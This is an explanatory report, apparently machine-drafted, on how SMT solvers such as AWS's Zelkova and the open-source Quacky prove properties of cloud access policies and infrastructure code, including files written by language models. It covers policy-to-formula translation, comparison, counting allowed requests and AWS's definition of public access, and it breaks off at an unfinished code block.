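# Solver-based checking of cloud configurations and access policies written by language models

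## What are cloud access policies and infrastructure code, and why check them with a solver?

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Customers manage these resources through text, including infrastructure-as-code, which describes the servers, networks and permissions that should exist, and access policies, which specify who may use them and how. Language models now draft a growing share of both. Because the text has an exact meaning, programs called SMT solvers can prove certain facts about it, such as that no stranger on the internet can read a given store of files. AWS has run such proofs for years on policies written by people.

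### Requests and policies

Every use of a cloud service is a request with four parts: the principal (who asks), the action (what they want to do), the resource (what they want to do it to) and the context (circumstances such as the caller's network address). *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an access policy as a function that maps each request to allow or deny.

On AWS the service that computes the answer is Identity and Access Management (IAM). Its policies are written in JSON, a plain-text format of nested names and values. Here is a small one for a program that uploads invoices:

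```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:eu-west-1:111122223333:key/*",
      "Condition": { "StringEquals":
        { "kms:ViaService": "s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com" } } },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
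      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/archive/*" }
  ] }
```

"Version" is the version of the policy language, not the policy itself. "Statement" contains a list of rules. The first rule allows one action, `s3:PutObject`, which uploads files to S3, the AWS file store. The string that begins with `arn` is an Amazon Resource Name, the standard identifier for a resource on AWS. This one covers every object in a bucket (a top-level container for files) named "invoices", because the asterisk matches any sequence of characters.

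The second rule is needed if the bucket uses encryption keys from the AWS Key Management Service (KMS). S3 then has to fetch a key on the program's behalf at each upload, and the program needs permission for that step too. The condition limits this permission to calls made through S3. The third rule forbids uploads to the archive folder. The policy doesn't specify a principal because an administrator attaches it to the role the program runs under, and that role is the principal.

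When AWS combines statements, a request fails by default, needs an explicit allow to succeed, and fails if any statement explicitly denies it, even if another allows it (AWS, 2025). An upload to `invoices/march.pdf` succeeds because the first statement allows it and no deny matches. An upload to `invoices/archive/march.pdf` fails because the third statement denies it, although the first allows it. An attempt to read `invoices/march.pdf` fails because no statement matches it.

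The basic rule is that a request needs at least one allow and no deny, but real accounts have more layers. A company can limit permissions across its whole organisation, for a single role, and for one login session, and a request must satisfy every limit that applies. A policy on the resource itself can sometimes grant access even when the role's own policy neither allows nor denies the request. To prove anything about access on AWS, a program must also model these interactions correctly.

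AWS also publishes Cedar, an open-source language for permissions inside an application, such as which users of a music service may download a track. Its `permit` and `forbid` rules combine the same way, and AWS designed the language so that solvers can analyse it.

### From text file to live network

The same customer also needs machines and a network. In AWS, a virtual private cloud (VPC) is a customer's isolated network within the provider's network. A security group lists the traffic that may enter or leave a machine. A route determines where the network sends packets bound for a given range of addresses.

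People can set these up by hand in a web console, but most teams of any size use infrastructure-as-code, commonly Terraform, which works with many providers, or CloudFormation, which is AWS's own. In Terraform, one rule of a security group looks like this:

```
resource "aws_security_group_rule" "admin" {
  type              = "ingress"
  protocol          = "tcp"
  from_port         = 22
  to_port           = 22
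  cidr_blocks       = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.web.id
}
```

The file describes an end state, and Terraform works out the steps to reach it. The plan command compares the file with what already exists and prints the resources Terraform would create, change or destroy. Before the changes are applied, a colleague or an automatic check usually reviews them in a pull request and accepts or refuses them. The apply command then calls the provider to make the changes.

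The rule above allows traffic on port 22, which administrators use for remote login, from `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address on the internet. With `10.0.0.0/8` instead, only machines on private networks could connect. Both versions are valid Terraform and can go through plan and apply without an error. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that the tool provisions a misconfiguration exactly as written, whereas a bug in an ordinary program may have no effect for years because nobody runs the code that contains it.

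### Why these files go wrong

Policy syntax is easy, but the vocabulary is very large. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AWS, counts over 20,000 distinct IAM actions across more than 400 services. AWS added 24 services and 1,760 operations in 2025. A policy author has to know the exact action name behind each call in the program, the address format of each resource, and dependencies that don't appear in the program's own code, such as the KMS permission in the invoice policy.

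AWS offers 1,473 ready-made "managed" policies, which are broad by design. In tests by Filieri and colleagues, even the best selection of managed policies granted about ten times as many permissions as the policies their tool derived from the application's code. Developers in a hurry grant even more access by attaching full administrator rights, which they intend to narrow later but often never do.

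Networks have a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes such configurations as graphs in which subnets, gateways and route tables have to fit inside a VPC, security groups have to match the machines behind them, and policies have to name resources that do not exist until the tool has created something else. The last line of the Terraform rule above is a small example, since the identifier it refers to does not exist until Terraform creates the group.

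Experienced developers also make mistakes when writing policies. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public code repositories that use Cedar or one of two other policy languages. Between 41% and 56% of the policies, depending on the language, failed that language's own validation tool.

When an access policy is too tight, a program stops working and someone complains, but a policy that is too loose produces no error. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a download link for some open-source image-recognition models into a public GitHub repository. The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives whoever holds it access to Azure storage. Wiz, the security company that found the link, describes the incident in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The token gave full control of the entire storage account instead of read-only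 access to the models. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also have overwritten the models that other people were downloading. When the token was due to expire in October 2021, someone extended it to 2051.

Wiz reported the link in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) says the link exposed no customer data, but acknowledges that its own scanning system had detected the link and that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

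This case is an imperfect example because people rather than a model made the token, and a SAS token of this kind is not an access policy in a file. The user's browser generates it and Azure keeps no record of it, so a solver would have had nothing to check. But the error is typical in that the download worked for everyone who was supposed to use it, and nothing failed for almost three years.

### How much of this do models write?

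The best evidence of how often AI agents write infrastructure code comes from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), for which Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe gathered 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened in 49,241 GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. They looked for traces of agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in the account that opened each request, signatures in its description, and credits in the individual commits. Before May 2025 they found fewer than 100 agent pull requests a month. In May 2026 they found 8,057, about 23% of the roughly 35,400 opened that month.

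Most of the growth came from what Barrak and colleagues call silent agents, where a developer submits the work under their own name and only the commits show that an agent took part. Maintainers merged 87% of these pull requests. About 11% of them dealt mainly with identity and access. About 14% widened somebody's permissions, compared with about 10% of human pull requests, though this difference is within the study's margin of error. Agent changes were also larger, with a median of around 300 lines for silent agents and 71 for humans, so reviewers have more to read in each one.

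These counts are probably too low, because code that a developer pastes in from a model leaves no trace and is counted as human-written. They also cover only GitHub repositories that the search could reach, and company practice, for which there is less evidence, may differ. In Pulumi's *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026), a survey of 510 engineers by a company that sells infrastructure tools, 29% said they use AI to write infrastructure code, yet 45% said agents already do half or more of their infrastructure work. Pulumi presents the answers to the second question as a share of "work" in one place and a share of code in another, so neither figure is very reliable. In the answers about control, which are easier to interpret, 62% said they let agents change live infrastructure with a person's approval, and 19% said they let them do it autonomously.

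### Testing some requests, proving something about all of them

A reviewer can check policies and infrastructure code by reading them, and a scanner can search them for known bad patterns, such as port 22 open to `0.0.0.0/0`. A tester can also try requests one at a time, using a simulator that AWS provides, and see which succeed. But a company with 1,000 roles, 10,000 resources and 20,000 possible actions has up to 200 billion combinations to try, even before considering the context of each request, and the tester won't think of most of them.

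An SMT solver works on the whole set at once. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and the theories are built-in rules for numbers, strings, bits and the like. To prove that a statement holds for all values, one hands the solver the opposite statement and asks for values that make *that* true. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample. If it establishes that none exist, the original statement holds in every case. (It can also run out of time and give no answer.)

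AWS illustrates this by asking whether x + y > x – y is always true. Testing a million pairs of positive numbers would reveal no failures. A solver instead looks for a counterexample by taking the opposite, x + y ≤ x – y, and simplifying it to y ≤ 0. It can then return x = 5 and y = –1, for which x + y is 4 and x – y is 6. If we add the assumption that y is positive, a counterexample would need both y > 0 and y ≤ 0, which is impossible, so the solver has proved the statement for infinitely many pairs without testing any of them.

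A solver can check claims about strings in the same way, which matters because access policies consist mostly of strings. For example, given the claim that joining text b to the end of text a always produces something longer than a, the solver finds a counterexample in which b is empty.

An AWS example with a real policy shows how a sensible test can mislead. A policy author wants to keep one user out of an S3 bucket and writes a statement that allows access to every principal *except* that user. The natural test is to send a request as the unwanted user. The request is denied, so the policy appears correct, but the bucket is open to everyone else in the world, including people who have not logged in. Zelkova, the AWS engine that translates policies into formulas for solvers, catches the mistake because it checks whether *any* request from the public can succeed.

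### The claim under test

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what must hold, and most of what language models produce doesn't have one. Nobody can define in logic what makes a legal memo correct, and even for ordinary software, writing a specification can take more work than writing the program. Cloud configuration seems to be an exception. The requirement "No member of the public can read this bucket" is a single sentence that translates into a formula, and hardly anyone with customer records in the bucket would dispute it.

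AWS has long built on this. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, presented such checks on access policies and networks as "provable security" well before language models wrote any of the files. A 2026 post on the same blog, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, describes automated reasoning as a way to verify what AI systems generate. A solver checks a policy the same way whoever wrote it, so the existing checks should carry over unchanged. This supports the claim that cloud configuration is the clearest current case of proof applied to AI output, because the desired property is simple and everyone agrees on it.

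The first half of that reason holds up fairly well, and the rest of the argument depends on the second. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts access errors with memory errors of the kind that crash a program. A crash is a defect whatever the programmer intended, but letting user A read user B's record is a defect only if someone meant to prevent it, and the code does not record that intention. Even the rule about public buckets has exceptions, since a bucket that holds images for a public website has to be public.

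## How does a solver prove something about an access policy?

AWS's Zelkova engine turns a policy into a logical formula, using a method that AWS made public in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues. The formula has variables for the parts of a request and is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. A question about access then becomes a question about whether some formula can be true.

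### From policy to formula

The formula for a whole policy writes out the rule that a request needs at least one allow and no deny:

```
policy     =  (allow1 OR allow2 OR ...)  AND NOT  (deny1 OR deny2 OR ...)
```

Each name in that line stands for the formula of one statement, which is true when the statement matches:

```
statement  =      (p is one of the listed principals)
              AND (a is one of the listed actions)
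              AND (r is one of the listed resources)
              AND (every condition holds)
```

Here p, a and r are the principal, action and resource of the request. One match within each list is enough, but all four lines must hold. A condition names a key, such as the caller's network address, and the values that key may take. A request might lack the key, so Zelkova gives each key two variables, one for whether it is present and one for its value. An ordinary condition holds if the key is present and its value is one of those the condition names.

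Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in an S3 bucket called cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants ("tas") read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the bucket, but denies students access to the answers.

```
X0:  a = "getObject" AND p = "students" AND r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"
X1:  a = "getObject" AND p = "tas"
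     AND (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" OR r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
X :  X0 OR X1

Y0:  a = "getObject" AND r matches "cs240/*"
Y1:  a = "getObject" AND p = "students" AND r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
Y :  Y0 AND NOT Y1
```

Y0 has no clause about p, because the first statement of Y applies to every principal.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose the university wants to know whether X is no more permissive than Y, meaning that Y allows every request that X allows. A counterexample would be a request that X allows and Y refuses, so the solver searches for a request that satisfies the formula "X AND NOT Y". If the formula is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and X is no more permissive than Y.

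In this case one can do the solver's work by hand. Y refuses a request either because Y0 fails or because Y1 matches. Everything X allows is a `getObject` on one of two files in cs240, so Y0 always holds. Y1 would need a student asking for `Answer.pdf`, but X0 gives students only `Exam.pdf`, and X1 applies only to teaching assistants. No request satisfies the formula, and that proves the claim for every user and every file without a list of either. (It also relies on p having a single value. A teaching assistant who was also enrolled as a student would get the answers under X and not under Y, but in these formulas nobody can be both.)

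The reverse formula, "Y AND NOT X", is easy to satisfy. For example, a student can read `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf` under Y but not under X. Worse, a principal who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant can read the answers, because the deny statement covers only students. Y leaves the bucket readable by anyone in the world, even though its explicit ban makes it look like the more careful policy.

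With both formulas in hand, there are four possible results, which Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, use to grade policies written by GPT-4 against versions known to be right:

| X AND NOT Y | Y AND NOT X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | X and Y allow the same requests |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | X is less permissive than Y |
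| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | X is more permissive than Y |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | neither contains the other |

The last result is common when two people write a policy for the same job, because each tends to allow something the other left out.

Comparison also lets users state a property without learning logic, because they can write it as a policy. In the university example, the administrators decide that reads of course files must come from the university's private network. Their reference policy has two statements. The first allows `getObject` to anyone if the request comes from that network, and the second allows every other action from anywhere. Without the second statement, an ordinary upload would count as a violation. Zelkova then checks whether a candidate policy allows anything that the reference policy doesn't. Policy Y fails because it lets someone outside the network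 read the exam.

A policy that allows nothing passes every check of this kind. Ruling that out also requires a lower limit, which is checked by putting the required permissions first and the candidate second, so that the candidate must allow everything required. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, used Zelkova this way in 2018 to make sure that a new customer's policy granted the permissions the service needed.

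In 2018, Zelkova returned only the verdict. As future work, Backes and colleagues proposed that it also show the user a concrete request explaining the verdict and suggest a repair.

### Wildcards, letter case and addresses

Most of the translation work involves strings. For a pattern with one or two asterisks, Zelkova uses three simple tests that solvers handle quickly: whether a string starts with, ends with or contains some text. The pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`". These tests can accept strings that don't match the pattern. For example, `ab*bc` would become "starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`", but `abc` passes both tests without matching, because the two pieces share the `b`. Zelkova has to exclude `abc` explicitly.

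The simple tests are not enough for patterns with three or more asterisks. Translating `a*b*c*d` as "starts with `a`, contains `b`, contains `c`, ends with `d`" would wrongly accept `acbd`, where `c` comes before `b`. For these patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark (which matches exactly one character), Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns that can specify order. Regular expressions are more exact than the simple tests but harder for solvers to handle.

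Letter case causes a similar problem because some AWS operators treat `Uploads` and `uploads` as the same and others don't. If all the conditions on a key ignore case, Zelkova converts the values to lower case before comparing them. But if a policy applies both kinds of operator to the same key, converting to lower case would make the case-sensitive comparison incorrect. Zelkova then leaves that comparison unchanged and writes the case-insensitive one as a regular expression that accepts either form of each letter, beginning `[uU][pP][lL]` for `uploads`.

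Network addresses are simpler. An IPv4 address is a number of 32 bits, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The range `11.22.33.0/24` contains every address that shares its first 24 bits, and `11.22.0.0/16` every address that shares its first 16. Zelkova blanks out the bits that don't matter and compares the rest:

```
C0:  (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100      for 11.22.33.0/24
C1:  (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000      for 11.22.0.0/16
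```

Each pair of digits after the `0x` is one of the address's four numbers, written in base 16, so 0B is 11, 16 is 22 and 21 is 33. Any address that satisfies C0 also satisfies C1, so the solver can prove that a policy restricted to the first range is no more permissive than the same policy restricted to the second. Conditions on numbers are even easier to check, because the policy language can compare numbers but can't do arithmetic with them.

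### A queue that anyone can write to

The variable for whether a key is present looks like bookkeeping, but one of the best examples in the 2018 paper turns on it. Amazon SQS is a service for message queues, in which one program leaves messages for another to pick up. Two policies each allow anybody to send messages to a queue, on condition that the messages come from one particular source, called `mytopic` here. They differ only in the operator:

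```
A:  "Condition": { "ArnEquals":
                     { "aws:SourceArn": "mytopic" } }
B:  "Condition": { "ForAllValues:ArnEquals":
                     { "aws:SourceArn": "mytopic" } }
```

Their formulas differ too:

```
A:  SourceArn is present AND SourceArn = "mytopic"
B:  IF SourceArn is present THEN SourceArn = "mytopic"
```

`ForAllValues` requires every value of the key in the request to be on the list. A request with no `SourceArn` has no values, so it meets the requirement, just as "every visitor today signed the book" is true on a day without visitors. Policy B therefore lets anyone write to the queue with a request that omits `SourceArn`. Zelkova marks policy A as closed to the public and policy B as open.

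A scanner that flags an asterisk in the principal only when no condition is attached would pass both policies, while a stricter one that flags every asterisk in the principal would flag both, including the safe one. Someone who had noticed the problem could add a rule about `ForAllValues` to a scanner. Zelkova doesn't need that rule because the flaw follows from the operator's meaning, which is already in the translation.

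### Several solvers at once

In theory these questions can be very hard to answer, because wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. The difficulty here is that a program looking for a string that matches some patterns and avoids others may have to track its position in all of them at once, and each new pattern multiplies the number of combinations. Six patterns with 20 positions each give 64 million combinations.

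Solvers can also fail on questions that look easy. Backes and colleagues tested two leading solvers, Microsoft's Z3 and the academic solver CVC4, on whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can absorb the extra `b`, but neither solver could prove this. Small changes in how Zelkova wrote a formula could also keep a solver from ever finishing a problem it had solved quickly before.

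AWS therefore built a third solver, Z3AUTOMATA. It converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In a sample of one million satisfiable questions, Z3 was fastest about 960,000 times and CVC4 about 40,000. Z3AUTOMATA was fastest only 525 times, but often on questions where the others would have run forever. It was never fastest on another million questions that were unsatisfiable. In the experience of Backes and colleagues, the simple string tests always settled those.

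If every solver runs out of time, or if the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, the answer is "unknown". That is neither a proof nor a counterexample, so a security check has to treat it as a failure. When a check for public access times out, AWS treats the bucket as public and may block access to it. This keeps the data safe, but it can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing. For that reason, AWS can't simply replace an old solver with a new one. When it tested cvc5, the successor to CVC4, each solver answered some questions on which the other timed out, so AWS kept both. By 2024 the set consisted of CVC4, cvc5, Z3 and a newer string solver called NFA2SAT (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*).

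In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and write the result. Services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The callers included AWS's own security team, whose tools scanned every internal account, opened a ticket with the owner for each violation and closed it when the owner fixed the policy. By 2022, AWS was generating a billion solver queries a day. A single call to Zelkova can start several solver queries, so the two volumes aren't directly comparable, but usage had clearly grown a great deal.

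More recently, D'Antoni and colleagues timed a check for public access on 700,000 policies that contain network addresses. The check took 8 milliseconds on average, and with the better of their two encodings only seven policies exceeded the three-second limit. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* that Zelkova had been in production for over seven years by 2025, and that it models one policy at a time and not how several policies interact.

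### The same method outside AWS

Zelkova's code is private, but the idea behind it is older, and other people have implemented it too. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces this kind of analysis back two decades, to tools for XACML, an earlier standard language for access policies. One of these tools, by Graham Hughes and Tevfik Bultan, compared policies to see which allowed more, but it searched only up to a fixed size, so it could miss violations beyond that.

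Bultan also helped create Quacky, an open-source tool from the University of California, Santa Barbara. It translates policies from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud into a common form and then into formulas that Z3 or another solver can check (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, *Quacky*, 2022). Azure and Google split a policy into a role, which lists actions, and an assignment, which gives the role to somebody, so Quacky joins the two first. The same formula then works for all three providers. Amazon funded part of the research, but Quacky's code is separate from Zelkova's.

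Stedi, which runs on AWS and sells software for storing and processing data, built its own checker to prove that no employee could reach customer data. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) took most of their formulas from the 2018 paper, gave them to Z3, and added a second test to the comparison. If Q is a policy that allows reading and writing customer files, and R is what some role may do, then "Q AND NOT R" is unsatisfiable when the role can do everything in Q. If it is satisfiable, the role lacks some of those permissions but may have others, so Stedi also checks "Q AND R", which is unsatisfiable only when the role can do nothing in Q.

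When the company checked which roles could read and write any S3 file, it expected three roles to have full access and the others to have none. The checker found a fourth role that could read any file but not write.

Stedi's version is slower and narrower than Zelkova. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median time was 58 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds, and the team had seen other cases take a minute or more. It also ignores conditions, so it couldn't have found the hole in the queue policy, and it doesn't cover policies attached to resources.

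*CloudSec* (2023) presents another rebuild, a library that its developers used to check thousands of permission records at once on Tapis, a platform outside AWS. AWS has also released an open-source tool that applies the same method to Cedar, using cvc5. For example, given a rule that lets users view items they own, the tool can determine whether anyone but the owner could ever view an item.

### Counting what a policy allows

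A comparison shows that one policy allows more than another, but not how much more. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) measures this by counting the requests that satisfy the formula, with a limit on the length of each string so that the count is finite.

One example from Eiers and colleagues comes from an AWS user forum, where someone wanted to open a bucket to only a few people. The first policy offered in reply denied everyone. The second allowed everyone to read the bucket, then denied anyone whose user ID didn't match one of three entries. Quacky counted about 84 billion permitted IDs out of 2.5 × 10³⁶ possible IDs of up to 20 characters. Nearly all of the 84 billion come from a single entry, `AROAEXAMPLEID:*`, which fixes 14 characters and leaves up to six free, each with 66 possible values, for a total of roughly 66⁶ IDs.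 When they removed that entry, the count fell to two. A scanner would find an asterisk in the policy's principal and might well flag the policy as public, although it admits only a tiny fraction of IDs.

Counting can also help people review a change. In December 2021 AWS altered the policy for its own automated support systems and by mistake added `s3:GetObject`, the action that reads the contents of files. A bot that tracks such changes posted the new version on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the action. A plain comparison would have reported the altered policy as "more permissive", but it would have reported the same for any added action, however harmless. In Quacky's count, removing `s3:GetObject` from the altered policy cut the number of allowed requests by a fifth, whereas removing `s3:DescribeJob` made no visible difference. But the mistake was serious because the action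 reads private data, which a count of requests doesn't measure. Quacky also counts requests for every possible file name, whether or not the file exists, unless the user supplies a list of real names.

Unlike the translation in the 2018 paper, Quacky's includes AWS's rules about which actions exist and which resources each can act on, so a solver can't return a request that AWS would never accept. The added rules make the analysis slower. Counting took 2.3 seconds on average for S3 policies from the forums and 31 seconds for policies on EC2, the AWS service for virtual machines.

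That is too slow for AWS, which runs some checks while the customer waits. But AWS does need to count the internet addresses a policy admits, because it treats a policy that admits too many as public. D'Antoni and colleagues found a way to get this count with a single ordinary solver query. They divide the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike, test one address from each group, and add up the sizes of the groups that are allowed. In their example, one statement allows Alice in from `14.0.0.0/7`, which covers all addresses that begin with 14 or 15. A second allows Bob in from `20.0.0.0/7`, which covers 20 and 21, and a third denies everything that begins with 14. This gives three groups to test. Addresses that begin with 14 are denied, while those that begin with 15 (about 17 million) and those that begin with 20 or 21 (about 34 million) are allowed, for a total of about 50 million.

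Counts can also guide repairs. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) starts with a policy that allows too much and a list of requests that must stay allowed, then narrows the policy step by step until the number of requests it allows is below a chosen limit.

### Does the problem need proofs?

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, presented a simplified version of Zelkova based on the 2018 paper. The speaker then used example policies to argue that most people don't need Zelkova and that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space".

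An ordinary program that compares the wildcards and subtracts what is denied from what is allowed would probably get most policies right. The policy language has no loops or arithmetic, and AWS's own figures lend the idea some support. D'Antoni and colleagues class about 71% of their 700,000 checks as trivial, and in 2018 the special solver for difficult patterns was the fastest in only 525 of two million cases. The queue policy isn't hard for a solver either. Zelkova gets it right because its translation is exact, and someone could write an exact translation without using a solver.

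The best reply concerns the other 29% of those checks, which come to around 200,000 policies. A program that handled all of them correctly, including missing keys, mixed letter case and overlapping patterns, would have to do nearly everything a solver does, and its author would have to get each case right by hand. At ten million checks a day, even a method that is right 99.9% of the time gives 10,000 wrong answers, and the errors would tend to fall on the complicated policies that people find hardest to review. Once the formula exists, the solver usually adds only milliseconds. So the objection has some force for a small company with a few dozen simple roles, but much less for a provider that checks everyone's policies, or for anyone who lets a program write policies faster than people can read them.

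The speaker's second complaint is harder to answer. A proof is only as good as its specification, and the speaker found that comparing policies makes broad specifications difficult to write. Even the university's rule about reading files, which covered one action, needed an extra statement to allow all other actions. Few people who manage a cloud account will write reference policies like that by hand.

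## What can be checked before deployment without writing a specification?

AWS found that its customers were also reluctant to write specifications, because doing so takes a lot of work up front and yields only a one-word answer. A few advanced customers wrote them anyway, but AWS could not expect everyone to.

AWS looked for specifications that customers would not have to write. Hardly anyone wants strangers to read their files, so AWS could define "public access" once and test every policy against that definition. When someone edits a policy, the previous version can serve as an upper limit on the access the new one allows. Where neither helps, software can list who has access and let the owner say whether each entry is right, which is much easier than specifying the correct access from scratch. Customers get all of this through IAM Access Analyzer, a service that AWS built on Zelkova and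 launched in December 2019.

### The custom policy checks

Access Analyzer offers three checks that rest on proofs. AWS calls them custom policy checks.

| Check | What the customer supplies | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | a policy and the type of resource it protects | the policy gives the public no access to that type of resource |
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | an existing policy, a new policy and their type | the new policy allows nothing that the existing one doesn't |
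| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | a policy, its type, and a list of actions, resources or both | the policy allows none of the listed access |

A policy's "type" is either identity or resource. An identity policy, such as the invoice policy shown earlier, attaches to a role or user. A resource policy attaches to a bucket, queue or other resource and names the principals who may use it. The public-access check works only on resource policies. AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* accepts 26 resource types, including buckets, queues, encryption keys and the policies that control who may take on a role.

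AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* checks a policy against a customer's list of actions, list of resources, or both. A list of actions alone covers those actions on any resource, and a list of resources alone covers any action on them. With both, the policy fails if it allows at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources. A security team might list `cloudtrail:StopLogging` and `cloudtrail:DeleteTrail`, which switch off or delete an account's activity log, and check every new policy in the company against that list. The list is still a specification of a sort, but it takes a few minutes to write and involves no logic.

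Each check returns PASS or FAIL. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the rare cases that Zelkova can't settle return FAIL. A FAIL therefore means only that the policy might allow the access, while a PASS gives "a high degree of assurance" that it doesn't. The checks use only the policies the customer sends. They can't look up whether an account belongs to a certain organisation, for example, so the new-access check can't compare two policies by the organisation or account number that a condition requires.

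Unlike the other three checks in Access Analyzer, policy validation compares a policy with the grammar of the policy language and with AWS's advice on good practice, then returns errors, warnings and suggestions. *Validate IAM Policy Using Terraform Run Tasks*, a talk from HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, starts with an engineer whose carefully written policy fails at the apply command because of a typo. Validation finds the typo earlier. But it takes no input about what the customer wants to prevent, and a policy that lets the wrong company read a bucket can still be grammatical. AWS lists validation beside the other three checks in its code-editor extension, so a team could easily see no warnings and mistakenly conclude that it has proved something about who has access.

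### What "public" means

The public-access check requires the least work from the customer, because AWS wrote the specification. According to D'Antoni and colleagues, the definition of "public" had to match what customers mean by the word and be exact enough for a solver to use. It also couldn't require any information from the customer, because AWS wanted people to be able to turn on protection with one click.

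That last requirement rules out asking customers whom they trust, so AWS infers it from the policy itself. A policy can let in people it can't sensibly trust, so the inference isn't circular. In an example from AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, a policy can trust account 111122223333, because somebody owns and controls that account, but it can't sensibly trust everybody whose first name is Andrew, because nobody controls the name and anyone can create a user called Andrew.

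According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a bucket policy as public until its evaluation shows otherwise. To qualify as non-public, the policy must limit access to fixed values of certain attributes, such as an account, an organisation or a network. Requiring requests to come from the network `vpc-91237329` meets this rule, but requiring them to come from `vpc-*` doesn't, because the identifier of every customer's VPC starts with `vpc-`.

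The results can look odd to someone who counts heads or restrictions. One of AWS's example policies opens a bucket to a whole organisation, which might have hundreds of thousands of users and roles, and it isn't public. Another admits only callers who meet all of these conditions:

- their user name is Alice
- they carry a tag for the finance department
- they belong to some AWS organisation
- they use two-factor authentication
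- they use an encrypted connection
- they call from the address `10.20.30.40` inside a VPC

That policy is public because a stranger can meet every restriction in it. They can open an AWS account, create a user called Alice, add the tag, set up an organisation and a VPC, and assign that address to a machine. Many human reviewers would probably rank the two policies the other way round.

A third policy allows everyone to read the bucket and then denies anyone outside one organisation. The first statement alone would make the policy public, but the two together don't, so the check has to work out how the statements combine. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) calls the property being checked "trust safety". The original check removed the parts of the policy that grant access only to trusted entities, then used a solver to determine whether the rest could allow at least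 one request. If it could, the policy was public.

### Drawing a line at 16.8 million addresses

Network addresses didn't fit this scheme. A policy normally names a handful of trusted accounts or networks out of an enormous number of possible ones, but a company may own a range such as `19.0.0.0/8`, which contains 16,777,216 addresses. Treating each address as a separate trusted party would make an ordinary company policy look public. If AWS instead trusted every range, a policy could cover the entire internet by listing a few hundred ranges.

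AWS counts a policy as public if it admits more IPv4 addresses than one /8 range contains, even if no single range in the policy is that large. AWS chose this limit, the size of the largest block that a single owner holds, after talking to customers. For IPv6, its S3 guide sets the limit at a /32 range.

This rule raised a technical problem, because an SMT solver looks for one request that satisfies a formula and doesn't count how many there are. AWS needed to count the different addresses from which at least one request would succeed. If Alice can read a thousand files from one address, that address counts once. D'Antoni and colleagues call this the "bounded projective IP-counting problem". It is "projective" because it counts the values of one variable and ignores the others, and "bounded" because AWS only has to know whether the count exceeds the limit.

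They solve this by grouping addresses, as described earlier. The policy in the Alice and Bob example admits about 50 million addresses, so it is public. Its full version also has a statement that lets in one AWS account from another 33 million addresses. Those don't count because the account is already a trusted entity, wherever its users connect from.

Adding up the groups caused a further difficulty, since NFA2SAT, one of the solvers in Zelkova's set, can't do arithmetic. D'Antoni and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the formula that does the sums in advance. The three groups in the example contain 16.8 million, 16.8 million and 33.6 million addresses. The limit is exceeded if the policy allows the largest group, or if it allows both of the smaller ones:

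```
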